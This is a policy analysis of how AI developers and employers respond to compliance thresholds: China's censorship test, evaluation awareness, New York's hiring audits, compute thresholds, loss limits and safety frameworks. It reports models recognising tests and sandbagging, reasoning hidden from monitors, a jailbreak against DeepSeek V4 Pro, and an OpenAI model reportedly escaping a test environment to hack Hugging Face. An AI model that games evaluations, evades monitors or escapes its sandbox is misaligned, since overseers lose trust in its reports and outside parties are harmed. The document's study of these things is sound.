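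A national standard has a higher status than a technical document, but this one is only recommended, so it isn't legally binding in itself. Bit Wise, writing about the May draft, expected that it might become binding in practice because developers need the regulator's approval to launch.

The two versions also have different rules for developers that miss a requirement. Under the 2024 document, a developer that fell short on some points could explain why, say how it would fix them, and report that it had "partially met" the requirements. It could also show that a different safeguard had the same effect. This would help a careful developer whose methods didn't match the rules, a problem that good child care centres may have had with American staffing rules. Under the 2025 appendix, a model's output counts as compliant only if it achieves every expected result, including both refusal rates.

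The 2025 standard also requires the question banks to cover every language the service supports, which the 2024 document did not. It adds far more detail on record-keeping. In a note to the 2025 standard, Georgetown University's translators say it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek are among the organisations that helped draft it. Leading companies therefore had a say in the pass marks they would face, much like the leading firm in Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's model. The drafters probably knew that good Chinese models could already reach those marks.

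### How developers prepare

In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that specialised agencies help AI companies pass the test, much as tutors prepare students for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) relays the story, but its title merges two of the question banks. The 2,000 questions are the general ones, and the 95 percent refusal rate applies to a separate bank of at least 500.

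The agencies could improve their clients' models or just prepare them for the expected questions. To find out which they do, researchers would have to test the models on forbidden topics that the agencies had not prepared them for.

Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, who said officials from the internet regulator came to the company's office to carry out the audit. The company failed without being sure why, asked other companies what they had done, made changes and passed on the second attempt. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said.

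This is one anonymous account, but it fits the idea of a weak firm improving to meet the threshold. It also shows a drawback of keeping the threshold secret. A company that doesn't know what it did wrong may copy its competitors' changes, whether or not they fix the problem.

Developers may be less honest in their paperwork about training data than about a chatbot's answers. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies can train on forbidden data and hide this from regulators. Officials can check a chatbot's answers by asking it questions, but checking its training data is much harder.

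### Behaviour outside the test

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Its censorship rate in Chinese was similar to that of the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

A developer that did only what it had to would produce this pattern if the regulator tested mainly in Chinese. Toyota's RAV4, which was strong on the side that the crash test hit and weak on the other, is a similar case. But a model could also pick up the difference without anyone intending it, because the Chinese text it learns from has already been censored. Moonshot may also have wanted a less restricted model for customers abroad, whom the Chinese rules don't try to protect. And CAISI's finding concerns a model that anyone can download,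 which may differ from the version that Moonshot registered for the Chinese public.

The mandated questions also don't include attempts to trick the model. Bit Wise gives an invented example of a chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, then describes them when the user claims to be studying foreign misinformation. Such a model could still pass. Bit Wise writes that such simple tricks don't work on commercial Chinese chatbots in practice, partly because companies also monitor conversations and usually end a chat after a refusal.

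The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a safety-testing company in Singapore, used a well-known, three-year-old trick to get past the safeguards of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The same trick failed on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. All three companies operate under the same Chinese rules, so the pass mark alone doesn't determine how robust a model is. Some developers do more than the written test requires, at least on this point.

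### Models that recognise a test

A test score predicts a model's behaviour well only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it detects that it is being tested rather than in real use.

Suppose a model has to refuse 95 percent of dangerous requests to pass a test. It detects the test in 60 percent of the questions and refuses all of those, but it refuses only 90 percent of the rest. It passes with a score of 96 percent. In real use, where requests don't look like a test, it refuses 90 percent of the dangerous ones.

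Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but a model could learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The developer could then report a misleading score in good faith, which penalties for fraud would not prevent. On a dangerous-capability test, where a low score is convenient, the model could instead perform below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

In June 2026, Neo Research reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Neo Research used a test designed by the American developer Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or continued operation. Neo Research then looked for signs that the model knew the situation was a test.

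Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on this measure, GLM 5.1 from the Chinese company Zhipu scored 39 percent and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17 percent. Anthropic's own Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80 percent. The Next Web treats these figures as the share of cases in which a model recognised the test and changed its behaviour, but Chow describes only recognition. To show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to compare what the model does when it suspects a test with what it does in the same situation when it doesn't.

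The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six downloadable models on the MASK benchmark. For every model, at least 93.9 percent of responses contained no sign of awareness, and at most 0.2 percent showed the model adapting its answer to the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Kimi K2.6 was one of the four exceptions.

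Both studies count only awareness that a model states, so a model that recognised a test without mentioning it would not appear in the figures. Even so, the contrast with Neo Research's results is large. A story in which someone threatens to shut the model down is easier to identify as a test than an ordinary question.

The Next Web connects Neo Research's findings to China's pre-launch assessments, but those consist largely of direct questions that a user might really ask, and Neo Research didn't measure whether models recognise such questions as tests. It is therefore uncertain how much evaluation awareness affects the Chinese pass marks. Evaluation awareness would be a more serious problem for the elaborate scenarios that evaluators use to find out whether a frontier model deceives its overseers.

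A regulator could make tests harder to recognise by drawing them from real conversations, and could check a model's behaviour after release as well as before. China requires some checks after release. Developers have to monitor their services and repeat the assessment after an important update. Bit Wise notes that the standard barely explains what makes an update important, which leaves a developer some freedom to call an update minor and skip the assessment.

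### What a test of political content can show

A high score on the Chinese test mainly means that a model avoids content the Communist Party forbids. The first of the standard's five groups of risks includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the country's image, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. The second covers discrimination. Developers need at least 50 general questions for each risk in these two groups, but only 20 for each risk in the other three. The bank of questions that a model must refuse has to cover only the first two groups.

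The other three groups include risks that most governments would recognise, such as breaches of privacy, harm to people's health and unreliable medical information. The 31 risks do not include biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that deceive their developers. In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to pay attention to such dangers but set no test for them, and it dropped that passage from the May 2024 draft.

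The newsletter AI Safety in China reports a similar difference in Chinese testing more widely. It cites a Chinese research institute's view that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values.

CAISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, a later Zhipu model, block fewer sensitive biological questions than those on the American models it used for comparison. The gap is what one would expect if Zhipu had concentrated on what its government tests, but it is weak evidence that the Chinese pass mark was the cause, because American developers have had no common pass mark either and have their own reasons for blocking such questions. In the same evaluation, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist attempts to trick it better than other downloadable Chinese models.

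The tests' political content also limits the evidence. Few customers want a chatbot that censors more than the state requires, so developers probably had little voluntary political censorship to cut back when the pass marks took effect. If they exceed the marks, the most likely reason is fear of the regulator. By contrast, some developers work voluntarily on catastrophic risks and could stop. China's experience can show how companies prepare for a mandatory test and how they might fit a model to it, but it is weak evidence about whether careful developers would lower their standards.

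### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

The central figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure, keep using the tool and still comply. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so publishing a low ratio could help someone sue.

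The law therefore can't show whether employers' scores cluster at a pass mark, but it can show what happens when companies must test a product and disclose the result while having a large say in whether the rule applies to them.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's detailed rules leave them to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may exclude some past data from the audit, such as a particular period, if it discloses the choice. Two audits can therefore report the same ratio after examining quite different evidence.

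Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe how their company, Eticas.ai, adapted its broader method for bias audits into software that carries out what Local Law 144 requires, which makes the legal minimum easier to meet. They also identify problems with the law, including which groups the tests cover and how reliable the data are. The software suggests that there is a market for doing only what the law requires, but it doesn't show that any employer gave up a fuller audit.

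#### Employers with no audit to show

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, posted by fewer than 5 percent of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 95 percent may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered and don't have to publish the decision.

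| The employer's situation | Why there is no audit |
|---|---|
| It uses no scoring or ranking software | The law doesn't apply |
| It uses the software, but the score has always been a minor factor | Lawful exemption |
| It reduced the weight of the score, or says it did, so that the law would not apply | Avoidance, or a breach if the change is only on paper |
| It relies heavily on the score and has published nothing | Breach |

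A job applicant looking at the employer's website sees the same thing in all four cases. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer has complied. Some of the avoidance might do good if a person now reads applications that software used to reject. But an employer could also leave the process unchanged and tell its recruiters to describe the score as one factor among many.

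Nearly all of the few audits that employers published reported impact ratios above 0.8, and Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain this too. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited and half get a ratio below 0.8. If those 50 decide, perhaps on a lawyer's advice, that the law doesn't cover them and publish nothing, every published ratio will be at least 0.8 although no tool has become fairer. A researcher who saw only the published audits could wrongly conclude that the tools had improved. The American cars that became light trucks had a similar effect on the count of taxed vehicles.

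#### Two checks of the same 32 companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited this enforcement and reported in December 2025 that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in the law's first two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. Applicants also have little way of knowing they have grounds to complain, because an employer that ignores the law probably won't tell them that software scored their application.

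The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may not be breaches, because the auditors faced some of the same uncertainty about exemptions as the students did. But exemptions alone can't explain so large a gap, which suggests that the department was missing breaches that a more thorough check would have found.

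Weak enforcement and employers' discretion make each other worse. An employer that wrongly decides it is exempt is unlikely to be challenged, so it has little reason to decide carefully. The American state laws on frontier models leave less to judgment because they use training compute and revenue to define who is covered. A regulator can check those figures more easily than it can find out how much a recruiter relied on a score.

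China's rules make a missing test much easier to notice, because a company needs approval before it launches a covered service. TC260's 2024 document also required developers to explain why they marked any provision "not applicable". If New York employers had to file a similar explanation whenever they used hiring software without an audit, the city could at least distinguish employers claiming an exemption from those ignoring the law.

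## Training-compute thresholds and what developers train

Unlike New York employers, who can argue that their hiring software is exempt, AI developers can't easily dispute how many operations went into training a model. But they choose that number, so a company could stop training slightly short of 10^26 operations to keep a model outside the state laws, or slightly short of 10^25 to stay below the European Union's threshold.

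### How avoidance would appear in the data

If developers were avoiding the American threshold of 10^26 operations, unusually many models would fall just below it, with a gap just above. A developer that wanted to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations could stay under the threshold by cutting its compute by a sixth. One that wanted to use 5 × 10^26 would have to cut four-fifths and accept a much weaker model, so it would probably cross the threshold and take on the duties.

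California's threshold of 10^26 operations covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. A cautious developer might leave a margin by pretraining with 7 × 10^25 operations and keeping the rest for updates. The total would still end up close to 10^26, so a developer trying only to stay under the threshold would have no reason to stop at a third of it.

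The incentive to stay below the compute threshold is much stronger for large companies that have never crossed it, so they are the most likely to hold a model below it. A company already above California's revenue threshold becomes subject to all of the state's duties at once when it trains its first model above the compute threshold. A company that has already trained such a model remains covered, so keeping its next model below the threshold avoids only the duties attached to that model.

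Researchers would need accurate training-compute figures to detect whether thresholds affect what developers train, and developers usually keep those figures secret. The main public source is a database of AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI updates daily. To find models above 10^25 operations, Epoch AI reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware for large training runs. It then searched benchmark results for other models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to exceed that threshold. But a good score is now weaker evidence of high training compute, because developers can achieve it with less.

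Outside estimates of training compute can differ widely. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, some people suggested in 2025 that xAI had completed a training run of 10^27 operations, while other estimates put it closer to 10^26. Much smaller errors would hide bunching just below a threshold. If ten models each used 9 × 10^25 operations and estimates could be off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the published figures would fall between 3 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^26. With errors spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, four or five of the ten models would appear to be above a 10^26 threshold.

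Epoch AI has also projected how many models will exceed different levels of compute, which could serve as the smooth curve that a bunching study needs. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in July 2026, and that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A large shortfall from these projections could mean that developers were avoiding the threshold or had found ways to train good models with less compute. The public estimates are too rough to show whether developers bunch at the American or European threshold.

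### Claude models under the American line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities and that outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind Claude.

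Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading models with roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That figure is more than ten times too high for any leading Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Such a model could also be missing from lists of frontier models. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the top ten by training compute when it was released, regardless of its capability.

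If developers were limiting training compute to avoid a legal threshold, we would expect capable models to bunch just below it, not far below it. Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, so a few could still be just under 10^26. The word "most" also suggests that at least one model was not under 10^26, in which case Anthropic is a frontier developer anyway.

Anthropic's position on the law is further evidence against the idea that developers train smaller models to avoid it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the training-compute threshold to 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish expected this change to bring more Claude models under the rules and to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A company that had shrunk its models to escape the law would be unlikely to ask for that, although asking is much easier than complying.

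McCandlish's expectation also implies that some Claude models used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Those models are above the European threshold, so Anthropic was not limiting their training compute to avoid it. Anthropic would also have gained less by keeping them under the American threshold, since the European duties to evaluate models and report incidents applied to them regardless.

### Cheaper methods and reinforcement learning

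Developers had begun to favour smaller models before California passed its law. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported that Anthropic and Google had released mid-sized models that year that matched or beat their earlier large ones. Smaller models are also cheaper to run. Anthropic was charging $75 per million output tokens (pieces of text) for its largest model, $15 for a newer mid-sized one and $4 for a small one. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, had already set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the difference in running costs is enough to explain why developers favoured smaller models.

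OpenAI's GPT-5 is a clearer case from 2025. According to an Epoch estimate cited by Transformer, it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Previous GPT models had each been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and continuing that trend would have taken about 10^27 operations.

Josh You of Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a training run of that size would need at least 200,000, probably more. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its customers and run experiments. Training models to reason at length was producing comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something better than its rivals' models. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September, after GPT-5 came out, so the law is an unlikely explanation.

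The estimate covers only pretraining. California would also count the reinforcement learning that followed, so the two models' legal totals may be closer than the estimate suggests. To stay under the American threshold without falling behind, a developer has to get more capability out of each operation.

Developers seem to have managed this. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change came roughly when reasoning models appeared and leading developers turned to reinforcement learning, but the timing isn't enough to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other improvements in training methods. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms in general and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

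OpenAI's pretraining also improved sharply in 2026, the first year California's law was in force. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributes the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. A company trying to keep its models small would probably not have made that investment, though better methods can improve pretraining without more operations.

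Cheaper methods therefore explain the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI better than avoiding the threshold does. There is much less evidence about companies approaching the threshold for the first time, which have the most to gain by staying below it.

### What a developer no longer has to do

A capable model that falls below the compute threshold is exempt from part of the law, even if its developer did not aim to stay below it. The table shows how California's law applies when a large frontier developer releases such a model. It draws on summaries by the National Law Review and the California State Assembly, and on the California Legislature's text.

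| Duty | For a model under 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | The duty remains, but the framework has to cover only the developer's frontier models |
| Publish a report with each new model | Not required for this model |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Not required for this model |
| Report critical safety incidents | The duty remains, but an incident involving only this model may fall outside the definition |
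| Protect whistleblowers | The duty remains |

McCandlish said that one serious incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. McCandlish's claim would fit the table if the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But McCandlish also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so the claim is weak evidence about the model's training compute.

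OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models for such incidents during training and testing. If "frontier model" kept its present definition, that rule would not cover a smaller model with the same abilities either.

*Distillation*, training a smaller model on a larger one's output, can widen the gap between a model's ability and the training compute the law counts. Understanding AI relays a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and used it to improve the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. If a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it to teach a small one trained with 4 × 10^25, California's count for the small model, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* describes it, doesn't appear to include the large model's training.

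The developer could then release the small model without the required report. It would still have duties for the large model, even if that model were never released, because the law covers risks from a company's internal use of frontier models.

Anthropic has published safety reports, which developers call *system cards*, for its smaller models anyway. Kaplan's post cites test results from the cards for Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 (from smallest to largest). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that even the Haiku card included an estimate of how much faster AI progress had become. Anthropic has not disclosed which models were below the threshold, but most of them were, so Haiku, as the smallest, very likely was too.

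That goes beyond what California's law requires, and Anthropic could do less of it without being fined. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents the law's disclosure rules as a way to produce evidence for future policy. If the most efficient developers stopped volunteering reports, lawmakers would lose evidence about some of the most capable models.

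Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would bring many of these models back under the law. Sacks objected that a threshold at that level could burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. Anthropic's version would apply only to large developers, which answers much of that objection. But a lower fixed threshold would also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given level of capability fell by two-thirds every year, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with about 10^25 operations just over two years later.

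### A common limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that leading developers agree on limits that depend partly on how well their models predict text. *Pretraining loss* measures this before any later training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

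The loss figures that OpenAI published for its own models, measured on its internal code, include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model began to produce major results in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki argues that pretraining creates new and often unexpected abilities, which later training only draws out. A limit based on loss could therefore restrain progress before anyone knew which abilities to test for. It would also account for better algorithms, which a compute threshold does not.

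Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would commit not to cross an agreed limit until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for today's monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit. Kaplan compared each model's loss with its score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

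| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning and were far more capable. A rule that barred any model with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Scores for three versions of Claude Sonnet also rose, from 130 to 133 to 140, with almost no change in loss.

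These comparisons come from a period when reinforcement learning was improving unusually fast, so they don't show that pretraining has stopped mattering. Pachocki had already acknowledged that reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its loss, and had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, but not against using it as one of several measures.

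Mowshowitz, writing on the blog thezvi, points out that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved a great deal. Mowshowitz also doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused the breakthrough in mathematics, since many other things were improving at the same time.

#### Comparing one developer with another

A common limit would also require developers to measure loss the same way. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 20. If one divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes would remove this difference.

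Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data, dividing the text the same way OpenAI did, and reported a loss of 0.819. Other developers would need access to the same data and would have to keep it out of training, because a model is unusually good at predicting text it was trained on.

Under a binding limit, a developer close to it would instead want its model to predict the test data slightly worse, which is easy to arrange. For example, it could leave some computer code out of pretraining and train the model on it later. Kaplan warned that developers could manipulate the measure once a limit depended on it. OpenAI acknowledges that new methods can blur the boundary between pretraining and later stages, which would make this manipulation harder to police.

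### When a limit moves effort elsewhere

An honest developer would also respond to a limit on pretraining by putting more compute into whatever remained unrestricted. Suppose a company has 12 units of compute to divide between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the model's capability is the product of the two. With no limit, the company gets the highest capability, 36, by using 6 units on each. If a rule limits pretraining to 4 units, the company moves the other 2 to reinforcement learning and reaches 4 × 8 = 32. Cutting pretraining by a third therefore lowers capability by only about 11 percent.

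Japanese carmakers similarly made their cars heavier, which the fuel-economy rules allowed, to get easier targets. For AI, switching to an unrestricted training method could matter more than the small loss of capability, because that method may carry different risks. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for results. If the rewards are badly designed, the model can learn to get high scores without doing what its developer intended.

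Anthropic's system cards offer some support for the idea that larger pretrained models behave better. On an automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But Kaplan cautioned that growing evaluation awareness complicates these results. The models may also differ in ways other than size.

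Kaplan accepted that larger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. This supports Pachocki's case because it leaves less for a monitor to read. Claude Mythos 5.1, a recent model, was also better than earlier ones at controlling the content of its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan still thinks monitors can catch specific misconduct, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if developers improve the monitors as models grow, but Pachocki expects pretraining to advance faster than monitoring.

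Kaplan would instead use a capability benchmark run after all training is complete, which would count gains from any source. Kaplan would combine this with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and with outside auditors who work inside the company. Kaplan also suggested a waiting period before a developer uses a new frontier model to help build its successor.

A limit based on a capability benchmark would have correctly ranked o3 as more advanced than GPT-4.5. But Pachocki points out that benchmarks become less useful as models improve, and that the ones developers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were already too easy for GPT-4. A developer close to a capability limit would also have a reason to test its model badly. Auditors inside the company would be more likely to notice this than a regulator who saw only the result.

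Developers could also put more effort into automated research, which a threshold for single training runs or a limit on loss would not directly restrict. In November 2026, a panel of experts appointed by Governor Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also recommended letting the government limit the use of AI to design AI.

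## Safety frameworks of frontier developers under disclosure laws

A training-compute threshold helps determine whether California's law covers a developer, but a large developer's obligations under the law depend mostly on its own safety framework. The state can fine a developer for breaking promises the developer chose to make, so the developer has a reason to promise less.

Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests a year and usually finishes one of them late. If its framework promises to finish all 20 on schedule, it risks a fine of up to $1 million every year. If it promises only 10, there is about a 50% chance that the late test is one it promised. If it promises "regular testing", it risks almost nothing. The developer can run the same 20 tests in each case, so a weaker promise doesn't prove that a company does less safety work, but it does make the work easier to drop later.

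Developers sometimes loosen their promises without any law. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it has used since September 2023. In October 2024, it reported finishing a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, saying this would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. If the deadline were in a framework that SB 53 covers, a delay like that could now break the law. But Anthropic made the change more than a year before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. To attribute such loosening to the law, one would have to show that developers weakened their promises more once it applied.

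### What developers had promised by December 2025

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by the time SB 53 took effect. All twelve described safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which they would halt development. Only seven said they would try to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, which guards against artificially low scores.

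These counts measure which topics a company covered, not how firmly it committed itself. In its framework, xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", wording so loose that the company could hardly violate it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the commitments more closely, scoring the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The paper also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion.

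| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the nuclear industry has had decades to develop its practices. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, because each commitment it includes had already been made by at least one AI company. However, scoring a framework involves judgment, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

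Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and most left themselves discretion over important steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Vague and weakened commitments were common before SB 53 took effect, although companies could have been preparing for the law since Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025.

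In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would not release a model with "High" capability until it had sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. For a "Critical" model, it would also require safeguards during development. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind defined its thresholds as the capabilities that could lead to severe harm without precautions.

These differences make the companies hard to compare. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing DeepMind's.

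Both companies also linked their safeguards to what other developers did. OpenAI considers *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose, and DeepMind said its framework would protect society only if other developers took similar precautions. Anterola and colleagues were still comparing these two versions in July 2026. Anthropic had revised its own policy four times since January, so its policy is a better test of what happened once the law applied.

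### Anthropic's two frameworks

In December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The company said its separate Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

A company that wanted to limit its legal risk without giving up its more ambitious goals would probably split its documents this way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* takes the split as proof that Anthropic will write one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary. A more favourable reading is that a company with a separate legal document can keep setting itself hard goals in public, because it is less likely to be fined for missing them.

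Anthropic replaced its voluntary policy on February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The table compares the new version with the previous one, based on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | No such commitment |
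| Protection against theft by hostile states | Anthropic would introduce it at a higher capability level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A model that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic would have to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No threshold at this level |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
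| Reports on overall risk | No regular series | One every three to six months |
| Future safety goals | Requirements tied to capability levels | A public list of goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as binding |

Most of the commitments Anthropic dropped concerned future models, and it kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. The old pledge to pause was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without similar protection.

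#### Whether the law caused the change

Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that had little to do with legal risk. It had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and by the time they ended, more powerful models were available.

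The company also said it could not implement some of the planned safeguards alone, particularly protection against the most capable state-backed thieves. It had expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

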